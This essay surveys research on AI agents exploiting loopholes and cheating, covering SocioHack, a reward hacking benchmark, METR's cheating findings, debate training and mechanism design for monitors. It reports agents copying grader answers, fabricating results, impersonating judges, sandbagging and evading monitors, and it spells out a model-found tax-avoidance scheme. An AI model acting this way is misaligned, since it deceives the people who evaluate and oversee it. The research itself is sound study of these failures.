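The clearest evidence on ability comes from tax. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 American tax-avoidance strategies, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. They gave language models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that would work, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7.

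One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier trace of it in court decisions, official documents or other sources they searched. The strategy combines a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, with a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses $1 million while the other gains $1 million. The fund first sells the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $900,000 loss to deduct. The other investors then put in enough money to bring the taxpayer's share down to 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, the taxpayer reports a gain of only $100,000. The taxpayer has a net deduction of $800,000, even though the two bets together lost nothing.

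Both models could have read about the other 36 strategies, but they probably weren't reciting them, since they failed on more than two-thirds of the cases. They also often missed when a strategy wouldn't work. When the researchers replaced one step with another that ruined the strategy, OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the 36 viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. Llama 3.3, an older kind of model that doesn't reason at length before answering, called 31 viable.

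These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do. The researchers asked for tax strategies, so the results don't show whether the models would look for loopholes unprompted. A tax authority could ask models the same question to find loopholes before taxpayers do, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 cases with the American one.

### Rediscovering loopholes that regulators closed

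A model may also find loopholes without being asked to. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, on subjects such as share sales by company insiders, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes. The last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

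The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, for ten rounds on each rule system. A round had four steps:

1. The model read the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, and wrote six plans for getting a high score. The instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and calculated a score. The first model never saw the list or the formulas for the consequences.
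3. A plan that broke a rule earned no reward. Other plans earned more for outscoring the rest of the six and for beating the best score so far.
4. Training made plans like the better ones more likely. When a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a new rule against it, and the first model saw that rule in the next round.

Gemini then compared the plans with the real amendments. On average, the plans exploited the loopholes behind 61.25% of the amendments to each regulation. Of the strategies the model found, 90.85% matched at least one amendment.

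The most striking case concerns drug patents. In the United States, a brand-name drug maker that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the generic by 30 months. Companies used to obtain several of these delays, until Congress limited them to one per application in 2003. The simulation left out that limit, and the first rule added in response to the model's plans closed the same loophole. The next rules restricted payments to generic firms for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules restricted tactics such as product hopping, where a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug. Bills before Congress would also restrict these tactics, but none had passed by 2026.

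Liu and colleagues describe this as a replay of the real reforms in their historical order, followed by reforms that Congress has not yet enacted, though they say the timing only tends to match. This is weak evidence of foresight, because three stages would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and both models had probably read about all three.

Several attempts to stop the exploitation achieved little. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly changed the share of amendments matched. This would be expected if most of the penalties were for breaking rules, because exploiting a loophole doesn't break any. Making the model's choices less random reduced the share from 70% to 57% on three of the regulations, but it did so by narrowing the range of plans the model tried.

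Patching continued for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems, with mixed results. Most scores peaked early, but the model kept finding exploits, from 12 under a basketball league's salary cap to 65 in airline ticketing. Many of the new rules banned only the visible form of an exploit, so later plans used the same trick in more compliant language. However, no plan passed in the final round in four of the five systems, so the accumulated rules seem to have had some effect.

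When asked to review its own exploits, the trained model flagged only 37% of them. It noticed exploits with obvious legal or ethical wording fairly well, but missed many that relied on vague procedures or on several rules interacting. Its refusals also depended on wording. The model often refused when told to "hack this system", but almost never when asked to write a high-scoring plan, even though those plans contained loopholes.

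### How much SocioHack proves

The 61.25% figure is less impressive compared with what the model could do without training. Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same limit of 60 plans per rule system. The table shows the percentage of amendments, or of the corresponding fixes for planted loopholes, that each method matched.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
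|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans, no training | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On real regulations, training improved the model's result by only 7.5 percentage points. Training may have a larger effect on the size of the payoff, since in a social-media simulation it produced a score 25 times as high as repeated prompting did.

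Training also didn't give the best results on either set of planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues suggest that each of these systems contains one main loophole, so a model has little left to learn once it has found it. They also report that a model trained only on the real regulations later scored more than 15 points higher on the planted loopholes than one trained on them directly. That would be worrying, because it suggests practice at exploiting some rules helps with exploiting others, but the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

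Another problem is that the model may well have read about the real loopholes, which came from news reports, forums and policy documents. In airline ticketing, its plan used hidden-city tickets, where a passenger books a cheap connecting flight and leaves at the stopover. Travellers have shared that trick online for years. But memory of particular institutions can't explain the results in the invented worlds, where the untrained model matched 60.60%.

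The matching could also be generous. Gemini credited the airline plan with nine of the ten amendments, including one on auditing fuel surcharges, apparently because the plan advised travellers to include fuel surcharges when comparing prices. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on 93 of 100 sampled matches, so errors this obvious may be uncommon. Still, Gemini simulated the consequences, wrote the new rules and judged the matches, with no real regulator involved.

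The experiment doesn't show that exploitation rises with capability either. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on four other small models, which matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments, and the larger ones had no clear advantage. SocioHack does show fairly well that a set of rules and an instruction to score highly are enough for a model to find loopholes, even when the developer doesn't ask for them.

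### When an honest solution is available

SocioHack rewarded the model for the highest score it could reach within the rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead measured how often AI agents take a shortcut when they could complete the task honestly. In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a large log file, which took about eight steps when done honestly. An agent running on o3 found a file in the folder containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and saw that the program never opened the trained model the task required. R1-Zero made up plausible results and submitted an empty file.

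Thaman tested 13 models, including these six. The harder versions required more honest work but left the available shortcuts unchanged.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Exploit rate (%) | Exploit rate, harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
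| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks, so the gap probably has more to do with training than with capability. Thaman cautions that all of their later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning.

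The comparison between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 supports the same reading. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but one took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs and the other in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks completed and exploit rate is only about 0.26.

The smallest percentages should be treated with some caution. Each model attempted ten instances of each six-step group of tasks, which makes 60 observations per group if every step counts once. A single exploit would then be 1.7%, yet Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in individual groups. The large gaps between models are more informative than differences of this size.

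Every model took more shortcuts on the harder versions. Thaman's explanation is that agents exploit a task when the honest solution takes too much more work than the shortcut. Suppose an honest solution takes *h* steps, a shortcut takes *s*, and training has made the agent willing to take up to *r* extra steps to avoid cheating. The agent then takes the shortcut when *h* > *s* + *r*. Successful honest solutions typically took 12 steps on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. With *s* = 2 and *r* = 15, the agent is honest at 12 steps and cheats at 23.

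Greater capability can shift this comparison toward honest work or toward cheating. An agent twice as efficient would need 11.5 steps for the harder version and would solve it honestly, even though it could find the shortcut in one step. But people tend to give better agents harder work, and at 40 steps the more efficient agent would cheat too.

The person who sets the task can also make *s* larger. Thaman blocked access to the grader's files, checked intermediate steps and made the scoring stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These changes worked against the shortcuts these models were using, but Thaman expects better models to find subtler ones, so evaluators would have to keep improving their defences.

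### Knowing better and doing it anyway

More capable models may exploit fewer loopholes because they better understand what people want. An agent that can't tell why a city pays for pothole repairs can't respect the purpose of the payment. Thaman's results for Anthropic's models are consistent with this, as Claude Opus 4.5 completed more tasks and took fewer shortcuts than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

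But an agent can know a solution is invalid and submit it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven leading agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and often submitted solutions that they had recognized as invalid. Reminding them that solutions had to be valid reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The rate is far higher than Thaman's, perhaps partly because the shortcuts were planted, so it's a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

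Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

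METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that a task forbids, so some of the cheating it counted broke rules rather than exploited loopholes.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That suggests the model that cheated most wasn't the most capable, but the comparison is partly circular, because counting every cheating attempt as a failure makes a model that cheats a lot look less capable than it is. METR also looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly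 ahead of the best models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so this kind of behaviour can have effects beyond the test.

### Training the same model to exploit less

If training can make a model more willing to exploit its objective, different training may make it less willing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The solver could therefore earn reward for a correct solution or for a wrong one that the judge was persuaded to accept.

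In the ordinary version of this training, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The solver's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

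The researchers then added a critic. The same model acted as both solver and critic, and the critic was rewarded with the share of votes the solver lost. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge received objections to bad solutions and stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic (72.6%) and training on the correct answers (77.3%).

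The stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy begins to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Slower learning may explain part of the stability, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate and used half of each batch to train the critic. But slower learning alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

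In early trials, the critic also exploited a loophole, winning almost every debate by writing at great length because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevented it from fully explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge.

Rewards also overrode instructions. In some runs the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward by attacking them, and late in training it rarely accepted one. In others they told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The reminder in *BAITBENCH* may have failed for a similar reason, if earlier training had rewarded those agents for high scores regardless of how they got them.

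A more capable agent will often have an overseer that is weak by comparison. To simulate this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length. A critic alone worked less well under this restriction, but accuracy nearly recovered when the solver could reply to the critic. This is encouraging, but the result comes from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Debate may work less well for questions of value or judgement, where it is harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

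### Telling the trends apart

An exploit rate alone can't show whether ability or willingness is changing. Suppose one agent finds 10% of the loopholes in its tasks and uses 80% of those it finds, while a more capable agent finds 80% and uses 10%. Both exploit 8% of the loopholes, but they call for different responses. If later training weakened the second agent's restraint until it also used 80% of what it found, its exploit rate would rise to 64%. The first agent's rate couldn't exceed 10% unless it found more loopholes.

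Researchers could measure a model's ability to find loopholes separately from its tendency to use them by planting loopholes in known places. They would ask one copy of the model to find as many as it could, and give another copy the same tasks without mentioning loopholes. The first copy's results would show how many loopholes the model can find, and the second's would show how many of those it chooses to use.

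To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need models of several sizes that had all received the same later training. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek models instead keeps the starting point fixed and changes the training. Researchers should also adjust the difficulty of the tasks so that each model succeeds honestly about equally often. Otherwise, a stronger model might look more trustworthy only because it found the honest solution easy. If larger models still used a bigger share of the loopholes they could find, this would be good evidence that capability itself increases willingness to exploit them. A smaller share would support the view that better understanding leads to more restraint.

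A fall in detected exploits might also mean that the models had become better at hiding them. METR says it could become more concerned if misbehavior became much less visible in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection. It is somewhat reassured that Sol cheated so overtly. Planted loopholes also help with this problem, because researchers can check the finished work for signs of an exploit without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

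Removing an agent's ability to find loopholes is unlikely to solve the problem. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search produces both exploits and discoveries. One of their examples is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that broke with convention and helped it beat a leading professional. A developer who wants such discoveries will also get an agent that is good at finding loopholes.

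Even a reliable fall in the exploit rate might not reduce the total loss. An agent that exploits one task in 100 and takes 1,000 euros each time costs its designer an average of 10 euros per task. A more capable agent that exploits only one task in 1,000 but takes 1 million euros each time costs 1,000 euros per task.

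## Can incentives be designed for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown?

A developer often has to decide what an AI agent may do before anyone knows what it can do or how it will use that ability. Mechanism design has dealt with similar ignorance for decades. An auctioneer doesn't know what each bidder would pay, but can choose rules under which bidders gain by revealing it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends this approach to AI agents. Unlike bidders, AI agents act as well as report information, and the designer may not know which actions they can take.

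The paper is preliminary and its examples are deliberately simple. Its most striking result is a scheme in which a weak and possibly biased monitor gets a stronger agent to do exactly what people want.

### Hiding ability and faking it

Bergemann and colleagues describe an agent by its type, which the designer can't see. A type has four parts: the actions the agent can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. An AI system can have preferences in this sense without feeling anything, as long as its choices are consistent enough for a designer to describe them as if the system were maximizing something.

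One assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. A system that can write working attack code can submit broken code to appear unable to, but a system without the skill can't submit working code. Passing a test therefore shows that a system has at least the tested ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it.

Treating a high score as proof of ability is reasonable as long as the test has no loophole. In Thaman's benchmark, an agent running on o3 copied the grader's answers, so it could have passed without the ability the task was meant to measure. A developer has to rule out such tricks first.

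A developer could combine tests, interviews, trial periods and permissions in endless ways. The revelation principle, a standard result that Bergemann and colleagues adapt to AI agents, lets the developer consider only direct arrangements, because these can produce any outcome that a more complicated arrangement can. In a direct arrangement, the agent reports its type, receives a plan and a set of rewards, and does best by reporting honestly and following the plan.

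Suppose that under an elaborate testing regime, a very capable agent does best by failing a test and accepting narrow permissions. The designer could instead ask the agent for its type and give it the same narrow permissions if it answers truthfully. The agent gains nothing by lying, because anything it could get with a lie was also available under the original regime, where it preferred the narrow permissions.

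The principle means that the designer loses nothing by considering only direct arrangements, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Those arrangements must also deter an agent from combining two deviations, such as pretending to be weak and then doing something dangerous that a weak agent could not do. If the types and actions are finite, a computer can quickly check whether rewards exist that support a given policy, but finding the best policy can be much harder. Honest obedience is only one equilibrium of the resulting game, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the task of ruling out others, including collusion between agents, to future work.

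### When a test can screen out bias

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to order asphalt. The right order each month is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1 million euros, and only the agent knows it. The city's loss is the square of the error, with the error measured in millions of euros. An agent with a bias of 0.1 wants to order 100,000 euros more than the city needs.

The city can cap the size of an order. A lower cap prevents more over-ordering but leaves the city short in months of high need. If the city knows the agent's bias, *b*, these effects balance at a cap of 1 − *b*. The table applies this rule to two systems, one that can handle orders of up to 0.8 million and one that can handle up to 1 million.

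| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with ability | Bias 0.4, cap 0.6 | Bias 0.1, cap 0.9 |
| Bias rises with ability | Bias 0.1, cap 0.8 | Bias 0.4, cap 0.6 |

If more capable systems are less biased, a test lets the city do as well as if it could see each system's type. The weaker system would benefit from the looser cap but can't demonstrate the ability required for it, and the stronger one has no reason to hide its ability.

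If bias rises with ability, the stronger system can fail the test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6. To prevent this, the city must never lower the cap as demonstrated ability rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that under this constraint, the city can do no better than set one cap for everyone, which makes the test useless.

By their formulas, that cap is about 0.71 if the two systems are equally common, and the city's average squared error is 0.047. The error would be 0.042 if the city knew each system's type, and 0.049 if it kept separate caps and every strong system sandbagged. Sandbagging does little harm in this example, though it would do more if the stronger system were more biased.

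AI companies already impose stricter conditions on models that show more dangerous abilities. This gives a model a reason to underperform if its training has made it respond to such consequences. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of an ability.

It isn't clear which row of the table describes real systems. In the model, bias is also a known function of ability, so measuring one reveals the other. Thaman's results suggest otherwise, since a test of ability alone could hardly have distinguished o3 from Claude Opus 4.5, which took far fewer shortcuts.

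### A biased monitor and a stronger agent

Suppose the city also has a monitor, a simpler AI system that can detect the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but can't tell how much asphalt the city needs. The monitor may have its own bias, *w*, meaning it favors orders that exceed the need by *w*.

The city could let the monitor approve the agent or replace its orders with a fixed order of 0.5. It could give the monitor more power by letting it set limits on orders, and more still by letting it choose the agent's rewards. With more power, the monitor can correct the agent more precisely, but it corrects towards its own aims. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is either 0 or 0.3. The paper's formulas imply that simple approval is best for the city if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above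 12%.

In Proposition 10, Bergemann and colleagues find a way to give the monitor control over rewards without letting it pursue its own aims. The monitor may choose only from a menu the designer has prepared.

1. The monitor reports the agent's bias as *b̂*, which selects one reward schedule from the menu.
2. For an order *a* between 0 and 1, the schedule deducts 2*b̂a* from the agent's reward. An agent with true bias *b* then orders the amount needed plus *b* − *b̂*. If the report is honest, the two biases cancel and the order is exactly right.
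3. The schedule also permits two extreme orders, *ā* and 1 − *ā*, and forbids everything else. With *ā* = 1.8, the agent may order 1.8 million euros of asphalt or sell 0.8 million from stock.
4. The rewards for the extreme orders make the agent choose 1.8 exactly when need plus *b* − *b̂* is above 1, and the sale when that sum is below 0. Neither happens after an honest report.

Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 but the monitor reports 0.2. When the city needs 0.6, the agent orders 0.7, which a monitor with a positive bias prefers. But when the city needs 0.95, adding the same 0.1 gives 1.05, and the agent orders 1.8, which is far too much even for the monitor. The threat of such extreme orders is meant to deter the monitor from misreporting the bias.

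The designer needs to know only an upper limit *w̄* on the size of the monitor's bias, not the value of either bias. If *ā* is greater than 1 + *w̄* + √(*w̄*² + 2*w̄*), the monitor does best by reporting honestly, and the agent's order is right every month.

### Where the guarantee gives way

The ceiling on the monitor's bias matters a great deal. The figures below are calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' model but do not appear in their paper. The calculations assume that every level of need is equally likely and that the monitor can vary its report freely.

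Suppose the monitor understates the agent's bias by a small amount, δ. Nearly every order moves δ closer to what the monitor wants, which reduces its squared error by about 2*w*δ. But in a fraction δ of months, the agent places the extreme order. The monitor's error in those months rises from *w* to about *ā* − 1 − *w*, which increases its average squared error by δ[(*ā* − 1 − *w*)² − *w*²]. The monitor stays honest if this increase exceeds the reduction, which simplifies to 2*āw* < (*ā* − 1)². With *ā* = 1.8, the condition is 3.6*w* < 0.64, so the guarantee holds for a bias below about 0.178.

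At a bias of 0.25, the monitor gains 0.50δ by understating and loses only 0.24δ, so it understates. For larger understatements, its loss changes by roughly −0.26δ + 2.05δ² − 0.67δ³, which is lowest at δ ≈ 0.066. The agent then orders about 66,000 euros too much in most months and places the 1.8 million euro order in about 6.6% of months. The city's mean squared error rises from zero to about 0.05, or a typical error of about 220,000 euros. The extreme orders account for more than nine-tenths of the mean squared error.

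Even then, the menu does somewhat better than letting this monitor choose any rewards it likes, which would give a mean squared error of 0.0625. A coarser menu could also keep the monitor honest. If the menu had schedules only for biases of 0 and 0.3, the monitor could only understate the bias by 0.3, and it would lose more than it gained by doing so. But an agent with a bias of 0.15 would then get the wrong correction whichever schedule the monitor chose.

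The city could instead raise the extreme order above 2, which restores the guarantee at a bias of 0.25. But a more extreme order also increases the error from honest mistakes. Suppose the monitor has no bias but underestimates the agent's by 0.05. With an extreme order of 1.8, the agent places it in 5% of months and the city's mean squared error is 0.036, compared with 0.0024 without the extreme options. With an extreme order of 2, the error is 0.055.

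Proposition 10 avoids this problem by assuming that the monitor sees the agent's bias perfectly. This is a strong assumption because the monitor is a weak system. Bergemann and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions. A small error can push the agent to a very different choice, as happened with the seller whose buyers all switched over one cent.

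Squared error also makes the extreme order look fairly mild, and a city can store or resell surplus asphalt. If the distant action were deleting a database or shutting down a hospital's network, few designers would accept it in 5% of cases to keep a monitor honest.

### Assumptions outside the mathematics

The designer in the model knows every action that any agent could take, but not which of them a particular agent can take. In the asphalt example, every action is an order of some size. A real agent might bribe the depot manager to report a shortage, or set up its own supplier, and the schedule has no entry for either. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown actions for future work and point to the economist Gabriel Carroll's contracts, which are designed for agents with unknown options.

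Forbidding an action is also easier in theory than in practice. The menu forbids an order of 1.2 by giving it a reward of minus infinity. Payment software could refuse such an order, but the agent could split it into two orders of 0.6 under different project names. The penalty would then depend on somebody recognizing that the two orders belong together, so it would no longer be infinite.

The agent must also value rewards as the designer assumes. An agent with a bias of 0.3 that gave rewards half the expected weight would still over-order by 0.15 in most months, even with an honest and accurate monitor. Bergemann and colleagues caution that an AI system's preferences may depend on its instructions, so a schedule that works under one prompt may fail under another.

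Some of their results for several agents also require very large rewards. They prove that a designer can obtain any feasible behaviour by scoring each agent's report against the others' reports, provided that different types hold different, known beliefs about one another. But the rewards in their proof grow as those beliefs become more alike. If the beliefs differ only a tenth as much, the designer may need rewards 100 times as large.

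Finally, the model covers one interaction under fixed rules. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer may want to change the rules after seeing what the agent does. An agent that anticipates this could behave well for a year to earn looser limits. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) addresses this problem and treats the terms on which an agent continues to operate as an incentive. The original framework also leaves open how to design rules for an agent that is unsure whether it is in a test or in real use, though a designer might be able to exploit that uncertainty.

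### Can rewards motivate software?

The law professor Noam Kolt doubts that ordinary incentives suit AI agents. A bonus works on a human manager because the manager wants money, while an AI agent may have no comparable self-interest. Developers might be able to build some in, but Kolt warns that this could create the conflicts of interest that incentives are supposed to solve. He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. Better incentives would not prevent such errors when the agent doesn't know the answer.

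The first objection has less force during training, because a training reward makes some behaviour more likely in future whether or not the system wants the reward. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned to attack correct solutions without any interest in money. Limits such as spending caps also restrict an agent regardless of what it wants.

The objection is stronger against rewards offered after training. In Proposition 10, the agent must respond correctly to whichever schedule the monitor selects. A developer would have to either train the agent separately under each schedule or produce one that already cares about reward and adjusts its behaviour when the schedule changes. The second kind of agent might well look for other ways to obtain reward.

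Kolt is right that incentives can't supply missing competence, but incompetence is not the only problem, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were evidently competent enough to break in. A cap limits the damage from both mistaken and biased orders, so the developer doesn't always need to know which kind of failure to expect.

### Governing agents through institutions

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the incentives in the environment where agents operate. A public document lists forbidden actions and the sanctions for them. Software compares the agents' logged actions and messages with this list and moves offenders between states such as "active", "warning", "fined" and "suspended". An agent can regain full permissions after a period of good behaviour. The system doesn't need access to an agent's internal workings.

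Their central condition is that the sanction must exceed the most an agent could gain by breaking a rule. The condition assumes that the software catches every violation. Suppose a forbidden deal earns an agent 10,000 euros and the sanction is 15,000. If the software catches every deal, the agent loses 5,000 on each. If it catches half, the expected sanction is 7,500 and the deal is profitable on average.

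The condition also compares obeying the rules with breaking them alone while everyone else obeys, but collusion is a joint violation. If a seller could gain 5 by breaking the rules alone but 20 as part of a cartel, a sanction of 10 would deter the lone violation and leave the cartel profitable. The designer would have to estimate what groups of agents could gain together. New agents may bring new ways to profit from a violation, which weakens Pierucci and colleagues' claim that designers need to verify the rules only once, however many agents join.

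The approach has some experimental support. In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report that agents in a simulated market colluded less when rules were enforced as they traded than when they had no rules or only a prompt prohibiting collusion. This result is useful for violations that a designer can name in advance. But an agent that uses a loophole does nothing the rules forbid, so it faces no sanction.

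Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They suggest that researchers could use their framework to stress-test rules for loopholes, such as states that receive too little monitoring, cycles that an agent can repeat without penalty, and thresholds that can be gamed, as householders in Ludlow did when they kept to nine windows to reduce their window tax.

### Rules that correct themselves

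In a response to Bergemann, Koh and Morris on her blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that designers should worry less about getting the rules right at the start and more about correcting them. She points out that a self-correcting system keeps comparing its state with a target and acts to close the gap. A system trained to maximize a reward has no such target, so nothing corrects it when the reward and the designer's purpose diverge.

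Her model is a kind of electricity market in which household devices such as water heaters submit bids every few minutes. When too many devices want power at once, the price rises and some of them wait. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15–17%. The market also kept demand within the local power line's capacity limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts.

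Kiesling also wants an institution with the authority to revise the rules when conditions change. In her view, Bergemann, Koh and Morris describe a designer with fixed beliefs, while a real electricity market has an operator that can learn from its mistakes.

Feedback works well for errors that someone can measure, but it can't correct a problem that nobody detects. Engineers can read the load on a power line directly, whereas nobody can directly measure how far an AI agent has departed from its user's purpose. By Kiesling's own account, the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack coordinated undetected for about three months.

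Participants can also manipulate the feedback. JP Morgan's traders found one loophole after another in California's electricity market, even though it also had frequent bids, changing prices and an operator that could revise its rules. Household water heaters are a much easier test because nobody programmed them to search for flaws in the market.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Kiesling's post, is that two tools that are each safe alone might together let an agent copy private data. The agent could do this long before a market that clears every five minutes next adjusts a price. Preventing the first leak would therefore require a restriction already in place, although feedback might prevent a second.

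## Can the loss from an unknown loophole be limited in advance?

Safeguards put in place beforehand can limit the damage from a loophole that nobody foresaw. The designer can pay the agent a share of the real result, keep it close to behaviour that people already trust, limit how hard it optimises, or limit its money and access. Each approach can bound the loss, but only under assumptions that sometimes fail.

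### A share of the real result

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a designer who knows at least one thing the agent can do but has no idea what else it can do. Suppose a company hires a manager who has one known option, which produces output worth 100 euros and costs the manager 25 euros' worth of effort. If the company pays the manager half of the output, it can count on keeping at least 25 euros on average:

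1. The known action would leave the manager 50 − 25 = 25 euros better off.
2. The manager will choose another action only if it is at least as good, so the manager ends up with at least 25 euros.
3. Effort never costs less than nothing, so the manager's pay must average at least 25 euros.
4. The company keeps as much as it pays out, so it also averages at least 25 euros.

In the worst case, the manager has a hidden option that takes no effort and produces only slightly more than 50 euros.

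In general, if the known action produces *y* at a cost of *c* and the manager's share is α, the company keeps (1 − α)/α euros for each euro it pays. Its guarantee is therefore (α*y* − *c*)(1 − α)/α. The guarantee is largest when the share is √(*c*/*y*), which is one half here. A share of 40% would guarantee 22.50 euros, and a share of 60% about 23.30.

A bonus can do much worse, even if it pays the same for the known action. Suppose the company pays 50 euros whenever output reaches 60. The manager may also have a gamble that takes no effort, with a 51% chance of producing 60 and a 49% chance of producing nothing. On average, the gamble earns the manager 25.50 euros, slightly more than the known action does, but it produces only 30.60 euros of output, which leaves the company 5.10.

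Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees the company more than the best share does. For any contract with a guarantee, he draws a straight line that touches the graph of pay against output at the worst case and never falls below the graph. A contract that pays along this line gives the manager at least as much as the original contract at every level of output, so the manager's minimum gain doesn't fall, and the company's guarantee is at least as good. Removing any fixed payment saves the company money and leaves a pure share of output.

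*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a company can do slightly better by choosing at random between shares. This works because no single set of hidden actions is the worst for every share. It helps only if the manager's hidden actions don't depend on which share the company draws.

Paying agents a share of output also suits designers with some other gaps in their knowledge. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for a designer who knows what every action costs and produces on average, but not how widely the results vary. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) considers designers who are unsure how effort translates into results.

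Carroll's protection costs the company money even when the manager has no hidden options. A company that knew there were none could pay just over 25 euros and keep nearly 75, but with a half share it keeps only 50.

The guarantee also requires the contract to reward the output the company wants. Suppose the manager can inflate the recorded output to 1,000 euros while producing nothing. The company then pays 500 euros for nothing, and a larger false record would cost it more. But if the company knows that the record can't overstate real output by more than 10 euros, the guarantee falls only from 25 to 15 euros. Paying the manager a share of a proxy can therefore still provide a guarantee, but only if the designer can limit the proxy's error in advance, including for actions nobody has thought of.

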